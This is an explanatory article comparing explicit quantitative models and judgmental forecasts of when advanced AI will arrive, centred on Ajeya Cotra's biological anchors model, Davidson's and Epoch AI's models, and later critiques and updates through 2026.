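# Explicit quantitative models and judgmental forecasting of AI timelines

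## Two ways to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some advanced level of ability. Forecasters usually give them as probabilities by year, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. These forecasts influence funding decisions. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the most important threshold for the organisation was whether AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and technical designs. If such AI was 40 to 80 years away, slower work, such as programmes for high school students, would look better.

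Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive in two main ways. Some build an explicit model, a set of inputs and formulas that any reader can inspect and change, and calculate the date from it. Others make a judgmental forecast, in which they weigh the evidence and state a probability without using a formula to produce it.

### What a timeline contains

A full timeline is a probability distribution over years. For each year, it gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50%, and the tails are the very early and very late dates.

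The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published eight members' distributions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans can. One member gave 39% by 2030, 75% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2034. This person could name no year for 90%, because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving at only 80% to 90%, since a catastrophe might come first. Their cumulative probability rises steeply until 2050 and then barely changes, which the median alone doesn't show. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting at least two points of a distribution for this reason. The mean doesn't help either, because it is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never come, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out.

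Mixing up these summary figures causes confusion. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and other newspapers compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new figure calculated from median inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, had actually moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030.

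### The terms forecasters use

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tended to picture something too small, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, warned that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean far less. Cotra quantified the transition as economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that she chose ten because growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year to 1% around the industrial revolution. The definition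 does not specify what the software looks like.

AGI has no settled definition. Davidson, whose model is described below, defines it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Samotsvety used a Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. The machine competes against a person whose general knowledge is in the top 5% and who can consult experts.

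Many explicit models are based on computation, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a large AI system takes so many FLOP that forecasters express the amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer get the same result with less computation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Because the releases were so close together, the gap reflects a difference between the two companies as much as progress over time. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a company that uses ten times the computation with methods three times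 as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

The rate of algorithmic progress is highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better training data. The rate strongly affects forecasts. If AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute and all of it must come from better algorithms, that would take three years at tenfold a year and about ten years at twofold.

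### One question worked both ways

A couple who want to know when they will have the deposit for a house can use a simple model. They need £40,000, have £10,000 and save £1,000 a month, so it will take 30 months. If they are unsure how much they will save, they can get a distribution by assigning probabilities, such as 25% to £750 a month, 50% to £1,000 and 25% to £1,500. The wait is then 40, 30 or 20 months with those same probabilities, and the median is 30. Anyone who reads the calculation can dispute a specific step. For example, a relative might point out that house prices are rising, so the deposit they need grows by £200 a month, and the middle case becomes 37.5 months.

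A friend who has known them for years might instead think about the old car, the job one of them hates and the last savings plan they dropped, then estimate a 50% chance that they buy within four years and a 20% chance that they never do. This estimate includes things the calculation leaves out, but nobody can check it line by line. The best available test is how often the friend has been right before.

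The two methods overlap, since models can rely on judgment for their inputs and forecasters can draw on models. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) publishes every formula but writes that he set the weights on the different versions of his model "using intuition". Some Samotsvety members gave substantial weight to Davidson's model when they made their judgments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* uses answers from superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) as inputs to Cotra's model.

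Modellers also use their own judgment to adjust their models' forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a model gave one of the project's forecasters, Brendan Halstead, a 70% chance that by January 2030 an AI would be so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. He felt this was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%. Forecasters call the final number, after any such adjustment, an all-things-considered view.

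### Epoch AI's comparison of early 2023

In January 2023, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, collected the best-known forecasts. Their *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* sorts these forecasts into "model-based" and "judgment-based".

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the probability someone holds before taking in a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The review calls models roughly "prior-forming" because they use only a few kinds of evidence, so their output is a starting point. Judges can read the models and then consider any other evidence, which makes their forecasts roughly "posterior-forming". The review averages the two groups separately because pooling them would count the models twice, once directly and once through the judges who had read them.

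Eight staff members then weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted them. They judged each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each forecaster or group by how likely it was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that its 30% predictions should come true about 30% of the time. Epoch AI scaled each person's weights to add up to one within each category, then averaged them across the staff. The weights measured relative trust, so staff did not necessarily share the resulting timelines.

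The comparison included five quantitative models. Cotra's biological anchors, or "bio anchors", estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI by analogy with the brain and evolution. Davidson's semi-informative priors and a "phase transitions" model use historical base rates. An insights-based model extrapolates the pace of major discoveries in AI, and the fifth model estimates when engineers could simulate a whole human brain. The judgmental forecasts came from Samotsvety, users of the prediction platform Metaculus, Cotra and Karnofsky personally, and a 2022 AI Impacts survey answered by 738 machine-learning researchers, 17% of those contacted.

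| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | | | | |
| Bio anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
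| *Weighted average* | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgment-based** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, personal | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Weighted average* | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

These figures are from early 2023, and forecasts have changed considerably since. By July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system was November 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

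### Why the models' average came out so late

Most of the 44-year gap between the two averages comes from the base-rate models, for reasons Davidson's model illustrates. The gap therefore doesn't show that models in general predict later arrival than human judges do.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since heard only how much research was going on and that AGI did not exist yet. This person has to estimate when AGI will arrive from how long such projects usually take, without knowing how close researchers are. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next try succeeds after N failures is 1/(N + 2). Counting each year as a try, the 64 failures by 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036.

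The rule would absurdly have had researchers in 1956 expect AGI within one year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out. So Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance based on other ambitious technologies, with a central value of 1/300. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n), which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. When he also counted growth in researchers or in computation as "tries", the figure rose to 8% and 15% respectively, because both were growing fast. His final blend, which includes some chance that AGI is impossible, gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

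Each year without AGI lowers the estimated chance that it will arrive the next year, so the cumulative probability rises very slowly. In the calendar-year version, the chance of still having no AGI m years after 2020 is 363/(363 + m). That chance falls to one half only in the 2380s, and to one tenth after the year 5000. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

The formula does not account for what AI systems can do. Davidson meant the result as a prior to be updated with other evidence. In a 2022 explainer, Epoch AI gave leaving out capabilities as a reason to think the near-term figures were too high, since AI systems were then far from AGI. The systems of 2026 are much stronger, so the same omission is now a reason to think the figures are too low.

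Wynroe and colleagues combined the models in a weighted linear average, with each weight representing the chance that the model's assumptions hold. Bio anchors has half the weight and gives a 78% chance of advanced AI by 2100, so it contributes 39 percentage points. The other four models share the remaining half and contribute about 12. The total is just over 50%, so the median falls near the end of the century.

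The combined forecast also depends heavily on who chooses the weights. One staff member gave bio anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Using the table's rounded figures for the same five models, one person's weights give about a 68% chance of advanced AI by 2100 and the other's give about 33%.

The review combined the judgments differently, using the geometric mean of odds, which is common practice for pooling forecasters who have each considered everything. For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%, whereas their linear average is 30%. The review warns that the models' average is very sensitive to the choice of method. On the rounded figures, the geometric method would lower the models' average for 2050 from about 29% to 24% and leave the 2100 figure unchanged. The models' curve is so shallow that a five-point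 change can shift a median by about a decade.

Without the base-rate models, the forecasts disagree much less. Bio anchors has a median of 2052 and Samotsvety 2043, and even that nine-year gap is hard to interpret because some of the table's figures are artefacts of curve-fitting. Karnofsky had written only that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance by 2036, but the review left that point out when it fitted his curve, and the table gives his forecast as 24% by 2030. Samotsvety averaged its eight members' medians and got 2041, while the review fitted curves to the same people's forecasts first and got 2043.

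The rows also cover different events. Bio anchors concerns AI that could make the economy grow ten times faster, and Cotra thought a system could do that while falling short of humans at some tasks. Samotsvety's forecast concerns an AI that can pass for a well-informed person under hostile questioning, and the group noted that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable. Either event could come years before the other, so the nine-year gap between the medians need not reflect a disagreement.

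## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model

The bio anchors model, which carries half the weight in Epoch AI's average of models, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a long draft that Cotra posted online. It estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI ("TAI"). In the 1990s, writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made a simpler version of this estimate. They estimated the brain's computing power and expected AGI once a computer that powerful cost about $1,000 or $10,000, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early, because a computer as powerful as a brain also needs the right program, and finding that program might take far more computation than running it.

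Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a single neural network capable enough that many copies of it would speed up economic growth tenfold. It separately estimates when a developer could pay for that computation. She used the single network as a stand-in because she could attach numbers to it. A collection of specialised systems might have the same effect earlier, and a shortage of training data might delay developers even after they could afford the computation.

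### From the brain to a training run

Cotra starts from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain does. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and the central estimate counts each firing as one to ten FLOP, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Neurons also do some processing, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so a neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much as a synapse to dominate the total. Some people find this much too simple for such a mysterious organ. Cotra accepts the central figure, with a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

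She then assumed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per second. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten. But human designs usually do worse than evolved ones (cameras are bulkier than eyes and have fewer megapixels), and she estimated that this would increase the compute needed by about a factor of a hundred.

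Cotra used six estimates, which she called anchors, of the computation needed to train the model. The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work through. A person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a baby into a productive adult. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10^27 because human designs are less efficient. She then used 10^28 in her forecast, ten thousand times the brain's total, because she doubted that training with so little computation could work.

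Three more anchors extrapolate from existing neural networks. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and larger networks need more data to set them. Going by the proportions of existing networks, Cotra expected one that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. From that she estimated how many data points it would need, and multiplied:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

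The seconds here are "subjective", meaning the time the model takes to process what a person would process in one second. The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how long an AI must act before it gets feedback that counts as one data point. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting a word. A StarCraft program may get none until a ten-minute game ends, and in natural selection the feedback was whether an animal reproduced, which took years. Cotra found horizons from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three anchors with median horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. With a nine-hour horizon (32,000 seconds) and 10^14 data points, the formula gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

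The genome anchor keeps the assumption of brain-sized computation but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. A model with so few parameters needs far fewer data points, though each one spans years. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about the same size. She calculated that if the anchor were right, training a mouse-sized network to pick up unfamiliar games quickly would have cost little more than $2 million, but nobody had trained one.

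The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, each performing some 10^4 FLOP per second, about as much as a nematode worm. Over roughly a billion years (about 10^16 seconds), that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
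| Lifetime | As much as one brain does while growing up, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 20% |
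| Evolution | As much as all ancestral nervous systems did | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | higher | 10% |

The weights come from a 2022 guide by Epoch AI. Some copies of the figures swap the short-horizon and long-horizon weights, but the neural-network anchors' combined weight is 65% either way. The combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

### When a developer could pay for it

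Cotra then projected three trends. She assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. In her projection, spending on the largest training run starts at about $1 billion and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, around 2050. She also assumed that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

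The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. In the model, the price halves twelve times by 2050, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10^20 FLOP and a budget of $800 billion buys about 3 × 10^32. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34, a hundred times more, and better algorithms have to make up the difference. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, a hundredfold gain takes 13 to 20 years, so on these rough figures training becomes affordable a few years before 2050.

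The spreadsheet does this for every anchor and every year, then adds up the weighted probabilities. The resulting median is 2053 (2052 in Epoch AI's table), which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overstated the chance of very early arrival, since unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay it. She thought it understated the chance of arrival late in the century, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Her own probability of arrival by 2036 was about 15%, a little below the spreadsheet's.

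### Changing the inputs

Because Cotra published the spreadsheet, a reader who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and see how the forecast changes. She did this herself in May 2021, in episode 7.5 of AXRP, Filan's podcast on AI risk research.

When Filan asked how much the spending assumption mattered, Cotra raised the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. Later years changed much less, because spending converges on the same 1% of GDP in both cases. When she made spending double every year, it reached that limit around 2035, and the probability for 2036 rose from 20% to 25%. Raising the limit to 10% of GDP mainly affected later decades, so whether a trillion-dollar training run is realistic matters little for forecasts of the next 15 years.

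Removing algorithmic progress had a larger effect, lowering the probability for 2036 from about 20% to 12% and the probability for 2100 from about 80% to 60%.

In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA: Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Phil*, Cotra described two ways in which such disagreements can improve a model. A critic who has studied hardware may have a better number for it, which Cotra can adopt. Another critic may work out in detail something she simplified and propose a better structure. The first kind of correction is easy to make in the spreadsheet, but the second requires building a new model.

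### Why Cotra did not extrapolate from AI's own record

Filan asked why anyone would study brains to forecast AI, when one could list what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extrapolate. Cotra calls this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and objects that people don't agree on what the vertical axis measures. One person might measure the share of jobs that AI has automated, put it at 0.1% and conclude that AGI is a thousand years away. Another might list human faculties, say that AI has already solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, and conclude that combining them will take only a few years. Others imagine AI progressing from bee to fish to bird to primate, or from baby to toddler to schoolchild.

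In Cotra's experience, people who forecast this way choose one axis and become overconfident because they don't account for all the others. FLOP is at least an axis that people can partly measure.

Filan suggested that biology might then be adding false precision. Cotra replied that it supplied real information, as did other outside evidence such as Davidson's semi-informative priors. She said someone who took every possible axis seriously might be uncertain between one year and a thousand, whereas she was uncertain between about 10 years and 80. She also saw surveys as a natural way to average over many people's axes. The best survey she knew of, Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of machine-learning researchers, gave dates broadly in line with hers, although small changes in question wording changed the answers a lot.

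Her argument about the overconfidence is convincing, but using FLOP doesn't settle the dispute about the axis, because the six anchors differ by a factor of 10^13 on how many FLOP correspond to transformative AI. The disagreement over bees and toddlers can continue as a disagreement over how to weight the anchors. Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism she had received was about those weights.

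### The judgment inside the model

Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise. As a check, she tried equal weights on all six anchors, and then on the three neural-network anchors alone. Neither change moved the median much. But equal weights on all six considerably changed the probability of transformative AI arriving within five or ten years, and the early years mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

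She also discounted any path that would have been cheap in 2020, reasoning that someone would already have taken it. If training a transformative model cost only $1 million, for example, it would be very unlikely that nobody had done so. The discount shrank as the cost rose and disappeared at about $30 billion. People who expected AGI within five years complained that this ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra partly agreed. She thought her dates would have been at least five years earlier, perhaps ten, without the discount and a related assumption that AI's usefulness grows gradually. That difference, which comes from an intuition about how efficient markets are, is about as large as the gap between the bio anchors and Samotsvety medians in Epoch AI's table.

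The ceilings on progress were guesses too. Computing hardware had improved by about 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years, and Cotra assumed it would improve by half as many over the next 80. She told Filan she had "basically nothing to go on" for the ceilings on algorithmic progress. These guesses weaken the forecast less than the others, because the ceilings mostly take effect after 2060.

Cotra used a probability distribution for the training requirement but only a single forecast for each of the three trends. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the single forecasts made the model overconfident. Alexander blames the model's late dates mainly on Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress, the trend she had said she researched least.

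### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, rejected the whole approach. He argued that a brain and an AI may use computation so differently that the amount the brain uses does not constrain how anyone will build AGI. Alexander compares the change Yudkowsky expected to the invention of the aeroplane. Engineers could build one in 1920 but not in 1900 because they had learned how, and measuring birds would not have predicted the date. Yudkowsky thought a new approach to AI would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Since many people were looking for one, he expected AGI well before the 2050s.

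He also pointed to the record of biological forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish yet another estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. Cotra had conceded a similar point to Filan, calling her method "kind of timeless" because someone could have made the same argument about the brain in 1950 or 1960 and reached a similar training requirement, despite the algorithmic progress since. She responded by making her distribution so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would barely change it.

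Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on these questions, replied that the report doesn't make the assumptions about AI development that Yudkowsky was attacking. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. He argues that with enough computation to repeat evolution's search, developers could probably reach transformative AI by brute force, and that new ideas would only reduce the computation needed. Cotra similarly told Filan that she was looking for an amount of computation that should be enough even if nobody learns anything fundamentally new, and that breakthroughs were a reason to expect AI sooner than her estimate.

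This reply works well for Open Philanthropy's spending decision, because an upper limit on the computation needed puts a lower limit on the chance that transformative AI arrives within 10 to 20 years. It is a much weaker defence of 2050 as a forecast, because an upper limit doesn't rule out arrival in 2030. Cotra didn't treat the model purely as a bound, since she told Filan that the median was the result she trusted most.

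The dispute resumed in 2026, when the model's dates already looked too late. In his retrospective, Alexander gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AGI before 2050 but defended much of Cotra's method. He said that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable, and that no change of approach had been large enough to make her calculations irrelevant. He also argued that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same dates.

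*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that the cancelling doesn't defend the model. A rough estimate built from five guesses can be useful if each is within about a factor of two, because the errors partly offset each other and the result is typically within a factor of five, but nobody had grounds to think the anchors were that accurate. Averaging helps when several methods measure the right thing with some noise, but not when none of them has any connection to how people will build AGI. The reply compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to aliens arriving. A prime minister who saw those tails would doubt the middle of the forecast too, even though the tails cancel out.

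The analogy is unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra deliberately included as a conservative case. But the point about averaging is sound, and agreement between the full model and its middle anchor isn't evidence that the middle anchor is right. Alexander concedes that the model's plausible result may have been luck. The evidence so far doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky's reasoning either. He expected a new approach to bring the date forward, but according to Alexander, the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed. According to the LessWrong reply, test-time compute, which lets a trained model do more computation while it answers, is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter answered that the gain was small compared with the many orders of magnitude that came from training.

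### Cotra's later forecasts

Long before this exchange, Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

One of her reasons was an error in one of the model's inputs. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. A more important reason was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because AI progress would then speed up so much that AI could soon do the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the short-horizon anchor look more plausible to her. She had also seen AI improve faster on some benchmarks than forecasters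 had predicted.

Cotra described the new numbers as volatile and listed pressures that might bias them. A large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, so she might be revising too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she heard far more criticism for forecasting it too late than too early, which might bias her toward earlier dates.

Her more recent public forecasts cover shorter periods. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated that year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. By then she was working at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long human experts would need for them. On 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering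 already felt "much too conservative".

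## The takeoff-speeds, Epoch and AI Futures models

Cotra moved her median to 2040 partly because she thought AI able to do most AI research would speed up work on its successors. Her spreadsheet could not represent this speedup. Tom Davidson, whose base-rate model appears in Epoch AI's comparison, published a second model in 2023 that includes it.

### Davidson's takeoff-speeds model

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful at some work to capable of all of it. Davidson measures it from when AI can do 20% of tasks to when it can do 100%, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts once an organisation could profit from handing it to AI and could make the change within a year.

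The model takes two amounts of effective compute as inputs. Davidson set the amount needed for AI that can do every task at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, using much the same method as Cotra. He set the amount for AI that can do 20% of tasks four orders of magnitude lower, at 10^32 FLOP. He chose the size of this gap after weighing seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

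In the simulation, companies then buy chips and train a larger AI, which can do more of the tasks in designing chips and algorithms. Its work adds to that of the human researchers, so algorithms improve faster and the next AI gets more effective compute. At the starting settings, each doubling of the effort put into software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. In a second feedback loop, spending grows about as fast as it can once investors notice that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, a point Davidson calls "wake-up".

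The research loop has little effect until late, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't, and those tasks slow down the rest. In a 2025 run with newer inputs, effective compute grew by five orders of magnitude in the six years it took AI to reach 85% of research tasks. It then grew by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation.

Some writers give the original date from Davidson's model as 2040, others as 2043. With Davidson's own settings, the model projects that AI will be able to do all the work in the economy by about 2040. The 2043 figure is a median, which Scott Alexander compares with Cotra's 2053 in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective. The difference looks like the usual one between a single run at central settings and the median of many runs with varied inputs.

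### Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) derives its compute requirement from language models, whereas Davidson took his from the brain. Scaling laws describe fairly precisely how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. The errors approach a floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between the model's errors and this floor determines how much evidence each word gives a judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as much text.

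If a model could write paper-length text that a careful judge couldn't distinguish from a scientist's, it could presumably do the intellectual work that goes into a scientific paper. Epoch AI treats the compute needed for such imitation as a rough upper bound on the compute needed to do that work, since an AI might do it well without imitating anyone perfectly.

The result depends heavily on the length of text. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, the gap shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so passing as human over a text ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. The compute requirement is therefore much higher if the test is a book than if it is a short report. Cotra's horizon lengths raise much the same problem.

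Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) connects a compute requirement to the whole economy. Davidson sets the growth of spending before and after wake-up by hand, whereas GATE's investors choose how much to spend on AI based on the returns they expect. Automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. At median settings, GATE gives a date of about 2034 for AGI. Neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their models are good descriptions of what happens after AI takes over AI research.

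### Checking the growth figures

By 2025, the models' inputs could be checked against five years of data. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold growth. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which explains some of the gap. About three quarters of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI puts at 200%.

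Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If growth is constant, the number of years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple. The middle rows below change only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
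| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| All of Epoch AI's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's actual median was later than 2042 because progress in her model slows as spending approaches its ceiling. The last row is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's other estimate of algorithmic progress, about tenfold a year, would cut the twelve years to under eight.

Alexander relies on a 2025 rerun of Davidson's model by John Crox, who puts growth at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original. Crox uses the same threefold algorithmic progress as Alexander but slightly faster growth in physical compute, which makes little difference. The 2.5 comes from the starting settings of Davidson's online model, in which spending increases training compute about 1.9-fold a year, algorithms improve about 1.25-fold, and chips get cheaper only slowly. Alexander's 3.6 seems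 to include a faster fall in chip prices. The gap between 2.5 and 3.6 matters more, since 2.5-fold growth would take 30 years to produce the same total increase.

Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gives about 2030, using Epoch AI's growth figures and Crox's own guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander presents the result as the effect of Epoch AI's numbers, but the new growth figures alone only move the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox's guess lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Both changes together give late 2028, and 2030 is the average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. The rerun's agreement with what forecasters now expect therefore depends a good deal on Crox's guess.

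### Why the input was so low

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed about 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy. The computation required halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system nobody has built. Alexander's explanation is that image classification was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easy gains. Algorithms have improved much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

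By the table's rough estimates, using the paper's rate unchanged would have brought the date forward by about four years, and the threefold rate brings it forward by another five. The wrong benchmark therefore made the forecast date later by slightly more than Cotra's adjustment did.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a different weakness. Cotra estimated how much less efficient the AI of 2020 was than the brain by comparing technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But her model counts algorithmic progress from 2020, so the starting date matters. Cotra relied on her wide distribution to cover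 such errors. At her rate of progress, starting ten years too early or too late produces an error of about 14-fold, which the distribution can absorb, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, the error is almost 60,000-fold.

Another commenter suggested that social pressure had more or less determined Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable, without meaning to deceive anyone. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it more to thinking and conversations than to events. Alexander answered that she had little freedom in choosing the rate of algorithmic progress because there was hardly any other research to use. The commenter replied that she had changed several other inputs in the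 2022 revision, so she had room to adjust.

Nobody can rule this out, and a similar explanation would fit almost any forecast close to respectable opinion. This explanation fits Cotra's adjustment better than the 16-month figure, which she took from the paper.

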